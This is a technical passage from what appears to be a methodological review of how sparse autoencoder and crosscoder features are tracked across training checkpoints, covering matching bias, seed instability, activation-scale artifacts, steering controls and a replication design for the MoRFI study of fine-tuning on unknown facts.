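Studying only features that survive matching can itself create a pattern. Stecher and colleagues find that 73 per cent of the smaller model's carriers already existed at step 1,000, and this share rises under stricter definitions of persistence.

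| Required checkpoints, out of six | Carriers | Already present at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| At least 5 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| All 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

They take this as evidence that the early-commitment result does not depend on the threshold. But step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints, so any feature present at all six is by definition present at step 1,000. The same 37 features appear in every row, and the percentage rises only because the stricter definitions exclude features that first appear later.

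Selective matching can also create a trend in average activation. If 100 features each start with a mean activation of 1.0, and half rise to 1.4 while half fall to 0.6, the overall average stays at 1.0. But if matching succeeds for 45 of the rising features and only 25 of the falling ones, perhaps because weak features are harder to find again, the matched features average 1.11, and the researcher would report a false 11 per cent rise.

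Matching on activations also introduces an opposite bias, because it favours features whose firing has barely changed and may drop those that training affected most. Researchers should report how many features they lost at each checkpoint and how the lost features differed from the rest.

In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the broadest features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest. Narrow features may really be short-lived, but they may also be harder for a new SAE to find again. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and matching their features would separate these explanations directly, because any apparent births and deaths between them must be artifacts.

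### How much do SAEs differ when only the seed changes?

Several studies from 2026 made this comparison. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels. They called a feature stable if the SAEs from both other seeds contained a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. After a billion tokens of training, the results depended heavily on sparsity.

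| Features allowed to fire per token | Features that fired regularly | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At the last level most features rarely or never fired, but even among the active ones, only about 16 per cent were stable. The three SAEs saw their data in the same order, which probably made them more alike, so fully independent SAEs might agree even less.

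In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another SAE. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones.

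Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 2 2B to compare SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference level, but only 2 per cent of features had a strict match in the reference SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

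Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on at most 256,000 activations, about a twentieth of the smallest of those budgets. Their matching rule is much more lenient, so the percentages don't apply to their results, but SAE instability could account for many of their births and deaths. They repeated the analysis with other seeds and the number of carriers varied by no more than 12 per cent, but this doesn't show that the carriers were the same ones.

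Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, as a group, span much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they are not just noise. But each SAE divides that region differently, which affects the trends its features show. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's average activation by 0.20 along one direction in a plane. Two SAEs can both describe this change correctly and show different trends. An SAE with a feature along that direction will show one rising feature. Another, whose two features in that plane lie at 45 degrees to the shift, could show one rising by 0.14 and the other falling by 0.14.

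A bootstrap that treats the dictionary as fixed, like MoRFI's, can't show whether features would reappear in another SAE. If MoRFI's 160 rising Llama features reappeared at the average rate for GPT-2, about 40 would have no counterpart. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison for Llama 3 8B in which only 30 per cent of features were shared, and at that rate 112 would have none. A feature without a counterpart may still measure a real change, but it would be a poor unit for explaining that change.

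### Joint dictionaries and their artifacts

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. In the notation of Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}_c + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^c_{\text{dec}},$$

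where $\mathbf{x}_c$ is the model's activation vector at checkpoint $c$. All checkpoints share the feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, but each has its own decoder. A feature's strength at a checkpoint is the length of its direction in that decoder, called its decoder norm.

Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three language models with about a billion parameters each, and detected features that emerged, persisted or disappeared during pretraining. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, and that more complex features begin to form later.

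A crosscoder's decoder norms don't depend on the prompts a researcher chooses after training it, so a bootstrap over those prompts would give the same trajectory every time and make it look perfectly certain. To measure the uncertainty, the researcher has to retrain the crosscoder with other seeds or other data.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the usual sparsity penalty produces false differences between models. The penalty is proportional to the feature's activation times the sum of its decoder norms. They call the first problem complete shrinkage. For a feature that doesn't overlap with any others, if its true contribution on a token is $c$ and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the crosscoder minimises $(c-u)^2 + \lambda u$, so its estimate is

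$$u = \max(0,\; c - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, contributions of 0.10, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.60 at four checkpoints become 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.40. A feature that was present at all four checkpoints would seem to emerge at the third.

The second problem is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model, with the same penalty as for a single shared feature. Across checkpoints, one unchanged concept could then look like one feature disappearing and another replacing it.

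Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed a test called Latent Scaling, which finds the multiple of a feature's contribution that best fits each model's activations. If the multiple is about the same for both models, the feature is not specific to either. A researcher could calculate this multiple at every checkpoint to get a trajectory, then use a bootstrap over prompts to properly test it for a trend.

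The team also trained a crosscoder with a BatchTopK rule, which keeps only the strongest activations in a batch instead of penalising decoder norms. Most of its chat-only features passed the test.

The penalty can also determine how many features seem to disappear during training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders on two Pythia-1.4B checkpoints, from step 71,000 and the end of training. With a weak penalty of the usual kind, 13.4 per cent of features belonged only to the earlier checkpoint. Tripling the penalty's strength reduced this to 0.15 per cent, and a different penalty, based on the combined length of both decoder directions, reduced it to zero.

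The choice of checkpoints can matter just as much. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to the weights that convert a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced the share to 0.02 per cent. Some decrease is natural, because early peaks can't be seen without the early checkpoints, but a percentage this sensitive to the choice of checkpoints is weak evidence about the model by itself. A broader result, the timing of the largest reorganisation, was more stable. It fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 dictionaries for Pythia models, and in the adjacent window in the other.

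### When the size of the activations changes

Features can share a large drift when the model's activation vectors become longer or shorter. In the smaller model that Stecher and colleagues studied, the average length fell by 56 to 59 per cent between steps 40,000 and 143,000 in three of the four layers. If the vectors shrank by 57 per cent and the SAE were fixed, the feature that started at 6 in the rotation example would fall to 0.3, because its threshold would stay at 4, and weaker features would stop activating.

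The fourth layer changed in the opposite direction. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the average length of its output rose from 62 to 99, its largest values shrank by a factor of seven, and the number of active SAE features dropped from 612 to 39. The model's overall loss kept improving. The SAE had become so poor at that layer that using its reconstruction did more harm than replacing the layer's output with an average. The drop in active features is therefore better evidence that the SAE was failing than that the model had lost concepts.

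Massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, are a more extreme case. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), early layers create them and late layers cancel them, so they dominate the middle layers, where MoRFI measures its features. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are absent at the start of training and often peak early before declining. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes their emergence as random and notes that the overall size of the activations has little direct effect on the model's computation, because each block rescales its input. Two training runs could therefore behave alike even if their massive activations differ greatly.

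In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in activations. SAEs rebuilt this direction from 38 to 106 overlapping features, almost none of which reappeared with another seed. If the massive activations along this direction grow by 10 per cent, all these features can change together. Because the features' activations are so large, they could also take many of the top places in a ranking by absolute change, such as MoRFI's.

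Massive activations can also hide a poor fit. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only two thirds of the variance outside the dominant direction. Researchers should therefore exclude that direction when they check reconstruction error at each checkpoint.

### Which normalisations help?

If the activation vectors change in overall size between checkpoints, the best simple correction is to rescale each checkpoint's vectors to a common typical length before they enter the SAE. The median length is safer than the mean because massive activations barely affect it. Rescaling the feature activations afterwards doesn't work. If the vectors halve in length, the feature in the example drops from 6 to 1, and doubling that gives 2 instead of the original 6.

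The divisor also has to be specific to the checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* divides by the length of the base model's average activation, which makes different models comparable but does not remove drift during fine-tuning. He and colleagues centre and scale their data separately at each checkpoint, which does remove it. Like subtracting the median change, this can remove a real effect, so trends are worth reporting both with and without rescaling.

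Massive activations need a different correction. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. MoRFI already excludes the start-of-text marker from its averages, so massive activations probably have little effect on its Llama results. Leaving out the first token barely helps for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share remains 99.7 per cent.

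Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared with another seed from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Scaling every token's vector to the same length barely changed reconstruction error in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

Researchers with an existing SAE can instead exclude features that point even slightly along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan set the limit at a squared cosine of 0.01, which removed at most 4 per cent of active features. Between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the 50 most important remaining features reappeared. Excluding features is the easiest option for a study of trends because it needs no retraining.

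### Repeating the trend test with several SAEs

The most direct way to find out whether a trend depends on the dictionary is to repeat the test with SAEs trained from different seeds:

1. Train several SAEs on the base model's activations, changing the seed and, if possible, the order of the data.
2. Run the complete selection with each SAE on the same checkpoints and prompts.
3. Match features between SAEs using only the base model, so that a feature's trend can't influence its match.
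4. For each feature, count how many SAEs contain a match, and how many of those matches also trend in the same direction.

Both counts are necessary, as these three invented features from a study with five SAEs show.

| Feature | SAEs that contain it | SAEs in which it trends | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | The trend does not depend on the SAE |
| Q | 5 | 2 | The trend is sensitive to small differences in direction or threshold |
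| R | 1 | 1 | The feature may be one of many ways to divide a shared region |

Feature R shouldn't automatically count as a false positive. Since unstable features tend to share a reproducible region, the researcher could test whether the model's activity in that whole region changes with the share of unknown facts. Dropping every feature without a match would bring back the bias towards survivors.

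Matching features on both direction and activation is best. Lim and colleagues found that stable features with similar directions also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower settings. The second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03, so a correlation check can identify features that are merely neighbours.

Five SAEs are too few to estimate a reappearance probability precisely. If the true probability is 0.75, an estimate from four comparisons has a standard error of 0.22. But five SAEs are enough to separate features that almost always reappear from those that almost never do, and most features in GPT-2 were in one of these two groups.

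Repeating the test requires only the language model's activation vectors from every checkpoint, with no further training of that model. For MoRFI's 42 Llama checkpoints and 10,461 questions, the vectors would take up about 72 gigabytes at two bytes per number if the questions averaged 20 tokens. However, agreement between SAEs can't replace repeated training runs, because all the SAEs would use activations from the same 42 models.

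Published SAEs often come with only one seed. Lim and colleagues' method can then estimate which features are likely to be stable from six simple statistics, such as how strongly a feature fires and how close its direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. A score combining all six statistics ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time on Pythia-70M. On GPT-2 the figure was 77 per cent after the team adjusted the statistics to the new model's scale, and worse than chance without that adjustment.

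## Do interventions confirm the selected features?

The tests so far use only observations of the model, whereas MoRFI's second stage intervenes by steering the model with one selected feature at a time. Dimakopoulos and colleagues use this stage as their main safeguard against chance trends, so it matters what a successful intervention can prove.

### From several hundred candidates to ten

The team steered the most damaged model, which had trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone. To steer with feature $k$, they changed the middle layer's activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ to

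$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\alpha\,s\,\Phi_k,$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and $c$ is 1 for adding and −1 for subtracting. The factor $s$ is the average length of the model's activation vectors on a separate set of instructions, so a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. The push is the same whether or not the feature is active.

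The search has four steps:

1. Steer with every candidate at a strength of 0.4, and drop those that do not improve accuracy on the development questions.
2. Keep the 40 with the highest accuracy.
3. Try each of them at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75.
4. Report the ten with the highest accuracy at their best strength.

The team ran this search separately for rising and falling features, and for adding and subtracting them, which gave four lists per model. The table shows the percentage accuracy with the best feature from each list.

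| Model | Unsteered | Rising, subtracted | Falling, added | Rising, added | Falling, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 15.7 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The paper reports relative gains in accuracy, which look larger than gains in percentage points. Intervening on Llama's best feature, 21682, raised accuracy from 17.8 to 23.8 per cent, a relative gain of 33.4 per cent but only 6 percentage points. The best relative gains were 19.0 per cent for Gemma and 39.8 per cent for Mistral. Llama and Mistral each closed just under two-fifths of the accuracy gap to the model trained only on known facts, and Gemma closed about a fifth.

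Only a few features had large effects. When the team subtracted each of Llama's 261 falling features, the best gave a relative gain of 33.4 per cent, the second 11.6, the third 3.8 and the tenth 1.2.

### Do the gains hold on new questions?

The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain this with Jensen's inequality. For two options with true means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and unbiased estimates $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$,

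$$E[\max(\hat\mu_1, \hat\mu_2)] \ge \max(\mu_1, \mu_2),$$

so the winning estimate is on average too high.

Suppose that steering with any one of 261 features changes 1,000 of the model's answers, and that each change is equally likely to gain or lose a correct one. No feature then has a real effect on accuracy, but the net gain has a standard deviation of about 32 questions. If the features were independent, the best of them would appear to gain about 89 questions by luck alone, a relative gain of nearly 5 per cent over the unsteered Llama model, which gets about 1,870 right. Many of the gains of 1 or 2 per cent in Llama's lists could therefore be luck, but feature 21682's gain of more than 600 questions is too large to be explained that way.

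Testing on new questions removes this bias. Dimakopoulos and colleagues took the best feature from each of the twelve lists, kept the strengths they had chosen on the development questions, and ran each setting once on the 10,481 test questions. For the models trained for 50 epochs, the mean relative gain was 21.2 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent on the development questions. The gain for Llama's features rose slightly, from 20.7 to 21.9 per cent, while the gain for Gemma's fell the most, from 14.5 to 10.4 per cent.

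The team also tested the twelve features at the other five training lengths, choosing a new strength for each on the development questions. Accuracy improved in 71 of the 72 combinations of feature and training length, and fell by 0.5 per cent in the other. These results make it very unlikely that the gains came from a lucky choice of questions, although they are not 72 independent confirmations, because they involve only twelve features and one set of test questions.

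A researcher without spare questions can correct the estimate instead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a confidence interval for the winner that allows for any dependence between candidates. The interval is wide when many candidates are close to the winner and approaches an ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead. Feature 21682 would need little correction, but the best features for adding a rising direction to Llama would need more because their gains are closer together (7.1, 5.9, 4.5 and 4.3 per cent).

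### The best of hundreds against ten controls

Testing on held-out questions corrects the estimated size of the best feature's effect, but it does not account for how many candidates that feature was chosen from. If features differ in their real effects, the best of 261 will usually be better than the best of ten, even if both groups come from the same population. A test on new questions would confirm this difference because it is real, even though it has nothing to do with how the researcher chose the groups.

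This affects MoRFI's comparison with its ten non-trending control features, which may never fire on these questions. Steering with the controls mostly had negligible or strongly negative effects, and their few gains were smaller than those of the top candidates. But the top candidates were chosen for their steering effects from 160 to 713 features, while the controls were not chosen this way. If trending features were no better for steering than the controls, each of the 170 features in the smallest comparison would be equally likely to come first, so the best of 160 candidates would still beat the best of ten controls 94 per cent of the time. With 713 candidates, the figure is 99 per cent.

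Steering in an arbitrary direction also normally harms performance. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by between 8 and 33 percentage points, although a simpler steering method with random directions brought modest gains on three tasks. We should therefore expect a control group of directions with no special role to do mostly damage, and we can infer little from that damage about how well the best of several hundred such directions would perform.

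### The best of hundreds against the best of forty

Comparing MoRFI with a ranking by the difference between the two extreme models is more informative. The features the two methods select overlap by only 18 to 41 per cent. For each model and trend direction, the team took the 40 highest-ranked features that MoRFI had rejected and steered with each one both ways at a strength of 0.4, which made 480 evaluations in twelve groups of 40.

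Accuracy improved in 108 of the interventions (22.5 per cent), and the average effect was negative in 11 of the 12 groups. In 11 groups, MoRFI's top feature outperformed the best rejected feature at the same strength. The last column of the table gives the chance that the best MoRFI candidate would do so if MoRFI's candidates and the rejected features were equally good for steering.

| Model and trend | MoRFI candidates | Steering | Rejected features that helped, of 40 | Best rejected feature | MoRFI's top feature | Chance of winning if equally good |
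|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rising | 160 | added | 6 | +7.3% | +7.2% | 80% |
| | | subtracted | 5 | +17.2% | +20.5% | 80% |
| Llama, falling | 261 | added | 4 | +5.2% | +19.2% | 87% |
| | | subtracted | 2 | +4.8% | +27.6% | 87% |
| Gemma, rising | 713 | added | 10 | +2.9% | +4.6% | 95% |
| | | subtracted | 11 | +5.3% | +13.9% | 95% |
| Gemma, falling | 463 | added | 11 | +3.7% | +17.9% | 92% |
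| | | subtracted | 7 | +3.3% | +10.5% | 92% |
| Mistral, rising | 642 | added | 6 | +8.1% | +16.0% | 94% |
| | | subtracted | 18 | +20.8% | +35.4% | 94% |
| Mistral, falling | 611 | added | 13 | +10.2% | +26.7% | 94% |
| | | subtracted | 15 | +7.4% | +13.0% | 94% |

The chances add up to 10.8 expected wins out of 12, so the larger search alone would produce almost exactly MoRFI's 11 wins. The true expectation is slightly lower, because the team chose MoRFI's top features at their best strengths and some other candidate may have done better at 0.4.

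The margins are better evidence for MoRFI. The 40 rejected features in Llama's "falling, subtracted" group had an average effect of −7.0 per cent, and the best reached +4.8. If their effects were roughly normally distributed, the best of 261 such features would reach about +8 per cent, far below the +27.6 of feature 21682. But steering effects can have long tails. In Llama's "rising, subtracted" group, the average was −7.3 per cent, yet one rejected feature reached +17.2, much higher than expected under a normal distribution. So I would not treat the margins as settled evidence without a search of equal size.

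### What would an equal search show?

A fairer control group would contain as many features as MoRFI's list. These would be drawn at random from features that fire on the questions but do not trend, matched to MoRFI's features for how often and how strongly they fire, and put through the same four steps. If MoRFI's best feature beat the best feature from each of 19 such groups, the one-sided p-value would be 0.05.

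If random groups usually contained a feature with a gain of 25 or 30 per cent, the trend filter would be little better than trying features at random, but if their best gains stayed near 10 per cent, the filter would clearly help to find effective features. A full search with 261 features takes up to 861 passes through the development questions. It would take less computation to screen every active feature once at a strength of 0.4 and then draw as many random groups as needed from the results.

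The team could make a simpler comparison with data it already has by reporting what share of MoRFI's candidates improved accuracy in the first step. That share could be compared with the 22.5 per cent for rejected features because, unlike a maximum, a share doesn't tend to grow with the number of candidates. One clue is that the published list for subtracting Llama's falling features on the training-length axis has only four entries instead of ten, so only four of those candidates can have passed the first step.

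Activation statistics may not find the best features for steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared the 100 top-ranked features with 32 sets that kept the top half but replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the original 100. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the activation difference explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in steering success. Both results fit MoRFI's finding that large endpoint differences predict steering effects poorly, but neither study tests whether steady trends predict them better.

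Other steering studies use many more controls for each direction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, fixed the settings for 109 interventions before testing them on new data, and compared each with 20 random directions of the same length. The learned directions moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random ones had almost no average effect. A single random direction is a much weaker control because it can have an effect of its own, as in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), where one shifted the measured outcome by 7.8 percentage points.

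Random directions also have a limitation that testing more of them does not remove. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with false claims. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect, but nearly all of them were almost perpendicular to the tested direction, so comparing against them could rule out little more than general disruption. The team built another 320 directions from the original examples after randomly reversing their labels. Four of these had a larger effect than the tested direction, and all four pointed much the same way as it did.

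For MoRFI, the equivalent would be to shuffle the mixture labels, select features that trend in the shuffled order, and steer with those features. They would trend as steadily as the real candidates, but not with the share of unknown facts. As with the reversed labels, some shuffles would stay close to the true order and select many of the same features, so the overlap between the lists would also have to be reported.

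### A trend and a steering effect are separate claims

A feature can trend without affecting the model's answers. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which make particular words more likely when researchers amplify them. They scored 100 random features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models on each property and found that few scored highly on both. Features in the middle layers, where MoRFI searches, tended to score low on both.

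MoRFI's trend tests measure only how strongly a feature responds to the questions, so they can't show whether the feature affects the model's answers. For example, a feature might rise because fine-tuning changed how the model represents place names, even if later layers don't use that change. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports a similar problem. Features that appeared to represent reasoning often tracked simpler patterns that accompany it, and steering with them barely changed benchmark results.

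Steering can also help when the trend is accidental. Suppose a feature's direction influences whether the model answers with a country or a city, and the feature happens to rise across the seven mixtures. MoRFI selects it, and subtracting it improves accuracy. The subtraction works because the direction affects the answer, so it would work just as well if the feature had never trended. The 108 successful evaluations of rejected features show that a feature can be useful for steering without passing MoRFI's selection.

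The best interventions also had the opposite sign from what we would expect. If fine-tuning harmed the model by raising some features and lowering others, subtracting the rising features and adding the falling ones should help, and doing the opposite should hurt. But in both Llama and Mistral, the best intervention was to subtract a falling feature, which pushes the model further in the direction that unknown facts had already moved it. Dimakopoulos and colleagues note that falling features can help when steered either way, but this makes it hard to interpret the gains as reversing the damage.

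They offer other evidence that steering restores lost knowledge. The model trained on known facts had also correctly answered 72 to 87 per cent of the questions that the other model got right only after steering. However, both models might simply do better on easier questions. The same percentage, calculated for the rejected features that improved accuracy, would provide a baseline.

The recovered answers were also concentrated in a few types of question. Among the newly correct answers from steering Llama's feature 20649 that the known-facts model also got right, 56.5 per cent were to questions about which country something was created in, though such questions make up about 9 per cent of the training set. These questions have relatively few plausible answers, so steering might raise accuracy by making common countries more likely, without restoring access to particular facts. Comparing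 the distribution of answers before and after steering would test this.

The gains seem connected to fine-tuning, because they grow with training length. For Llama's feature 21682, the relative gain rises from 8.0 per cent in the early-stopped model to 33.4 per cent after 50 epochs. Steering the model trained on known facts would help test whether the feature repairs the effects of unknown facts. If that model's accuracy improved by as much, the feature would instead be a general aid to answering these questions.

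### Pushing past the original state

The best interventions are also much larger than the change they are meant to reverse. In Llama, the average activation vectors of the two extreme models are 2.03 units apart, while the four best interventions are 3.89 to 7.78 units long. Across all three models, the best interventions were 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as the shift caused by replacing known facts with unknown ones.

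This understates the mismatch for a single feature, because the full shift combines changes along many directions. If the shift in Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a feature's direction, only about 0.4 units of it would lie along that direction. A push of 7.78 units would then be 19 times that amount. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that steering leaves the model in a state unlike that of either extreme model, and that it does not show that the features are the mechanism of forgetting. They suggest that later layers may correct for imprecise pushes.

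Their test of the whole shift is closer to a reversal. They combined the changes in all SAE features between the two extreme models into one direction. Subtracting it improved accuracy in all three models and adding it reduced accuracy, as expected if the shift contributed to the damage. Single features mostly produced larger gains, which the team takes as evidence that the useful signal is concentrated in a few features. But those features were the best of hundreds, while there was only one combined direction, so the larger search could explain some of the difference.

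A more direct test of a single trend would change the feature only by as much as fine-tuning did. For each question, researchers could set the feature's activation in the damaged model to its value in the model trained on known facts, leaving the other features alone. If accuracy improved, that would show that the change in this feature contributed to the loss of accuracy, but researchers would still need repeated training runs to show that unknown facts caused the change.

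## How can the whole test be set up and checked?

Suppose a team wants to repeat the MoRFI experiment so that its results support claims about unknown facts in general, not just about the models it trained. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B three times on each of the seven mixtures, with a new seed and a new draw of training questions each time, for 21 runs in total. At 50 epochs per run, this takes about as much compute as Dimakopoulos and colleagues used for each base model.

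### The procedure

1. Write down the claim and the unit of replication. Here the claim is that, with this base model and training recipe, a larger share of unknown facts raises or lowers a feature's mean activation on questions of this kind. The unit is the training run, so there are 21 observations.
2. Fix the feature set, the trend statistic, the correction and K before looking at any trend.
3. Split the 10,461 questions at random into a selection half and a confirmation half.
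4. On the selection half, drop features that almost never fire in any of the 21 models, without using the mixture labels.
5. On the confirmation half, average each feature's activation over the questions, which gives 21 numbers per feature. Compute their correlation with the share of unknown facts.
6. Shuffle the labels over the 21 runs, using the same shuffle for every feature, and count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one.
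7. Turn the counts into p-values and correct them for all the features that remained after step 4.
8. For each selected feature, report the rise from 0 to 100 per cent unknown facts, with an interval from a bootstrap that redraws runs and questions together, like the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues.
9. On the selection half, resample the questions and compute each feature's selection frequency for the top K. Report it separately, as a measure of stability.

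In pseudocode, steps 5 to 8 are:

```
d[run]     = share of unknown facts in the run's training data
x[run, f]  = mean activation of feature f on the confirmation questions

obs[f] = |correlation(d, x[:, f])|
b[f]   = 0
repeat R times:
    s = shuffle(d)
    for each f:  if |correlation(s, x[:, f])| >= obs[f]:  b[f] += 1
p[f]     = (b[f] + 1) / (R + 1)
selected = correct(p)

repeat 10,000 times:
    q = draw confirmation questions with replacement
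    k = for each mixture, draw 2 of its 3 runs with replacement
    for each f in selected:
        rise[f] = 100 * slope of activation against d, on q and k
interval[f] = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of rise[f]
```

### Choices to settle before training

The first step is to choose the unit of replication, because a mistake there invalidates everything after it. The 21 models produce 219,681 activations per feature on the full question set. Treating these as independent, which biologists call pseudoreplication, would make almost any difference between runs significant. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this mistake in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent.

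Correlation is a convenient trend statistic because it uses the size of the changes as well as their order, and it puts features with strong and weak activations on the same scale. It can also stay high for features that plateau, which MoRFI tends to reject. For example, a feature that rises steadily up to 50 per cent unknown facts and then stays level has a correlation of 0.91 before noise. For a single feature, the slope would give exactly the same p-value, because shuffling doesn't change the spread of the labels or the activations.

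Baker and Li registered their metrics and main comparisons in advance, chose one training setting using pilot runs kept separate from the 13 test runs, and labelled later comparisons as exploratory.

The activity filter in step 4 is safe because it ignores the mixture labels, but other filters can bias the correction. According to *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010), a filter avoids this bias only if it removes unaffected features evenly across the range of p-values. Dropping features that differ little between the two extreme mixtures would violate this condition because it removes mostly large p-values.

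Splitting the questions prevents luck in the choice of questions from affecting both the selection and the estimates, but it doesn't address luck in training. If the team picked 200 trending features on the selection half and then corrected for only 200 tests on the confirmation half, any accident of training would affect both the selection and the confirmation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of reuse circular analysis, or "double dipping".

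The team would gain very little by splitting the runs instead, using one run per mixture to choose 200 candidates and the other 14 runs to test them. If chance differences between runs are roughly normal, a feature needs a correlation of about 0.83 across the 14 runs to pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, and about 0.84 across all 21 runs to pass one for 32,768. With the split, a feature would also have to be chosen as one of the 200 candidates before it could be tested.

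The order of the training runs matters too. If the team trained all the models with few unknown facts first and then updated its software, the update could produce a trend. Assigning runs to dates and machines at random prevents this. If the runs come in three batches, with one run of each mixture per batch, the test should shuffle labels only within batches. That still leaves $5{,}040^3$, or about 128 billion, arrangements.

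### One feature from start to finish

Here are invented results for one feature.

| Unknown facts | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Second run | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Third run | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The feature would fail MoRFI's trend tests on the first row alone, because four pairs fall, but would pass on the second alone, because only two do. Together, the 21 values have a correlation of 0.81 with the share of unknown facts. An ordinary t-test for the slope gives a p-value of about 0.000008, and shuffling should give a similar one. That is above 0.0000015, the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features, but it passes a Benjamini-Hochberg correction if at least six features have p-values this low.

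The best-fitting line rises by 0.099 from 0 to 100 per cent unknown facts. A bootstrap that draws three runs with replacement from the three at each mixture gives this rise a standard error of 0.015, which is too small. Hesterberg explains that the underestimate in stratified data depends on the size of each stratum, which here is three runs, not the total of 21. Drawing two runs per mixture instead of three corrects the underestimate exactly for a mean, and the standard error becomes 0.018. The 95 per cent interval is then roughly 0.06 to 0.13, ignoring the small contribution from the choice of questions.

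Estimates for selected features will still be somewhat too large on average, because lucky runs helped some of them to pass.

### How many shuffles?

There are

$$\frac{21!}{(3!)^7} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{14}$$

distinct ways to assign the labels, about 180 million million, so the team has to sample them. If $b$ of $R$ random shuffles give a correlation at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

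$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

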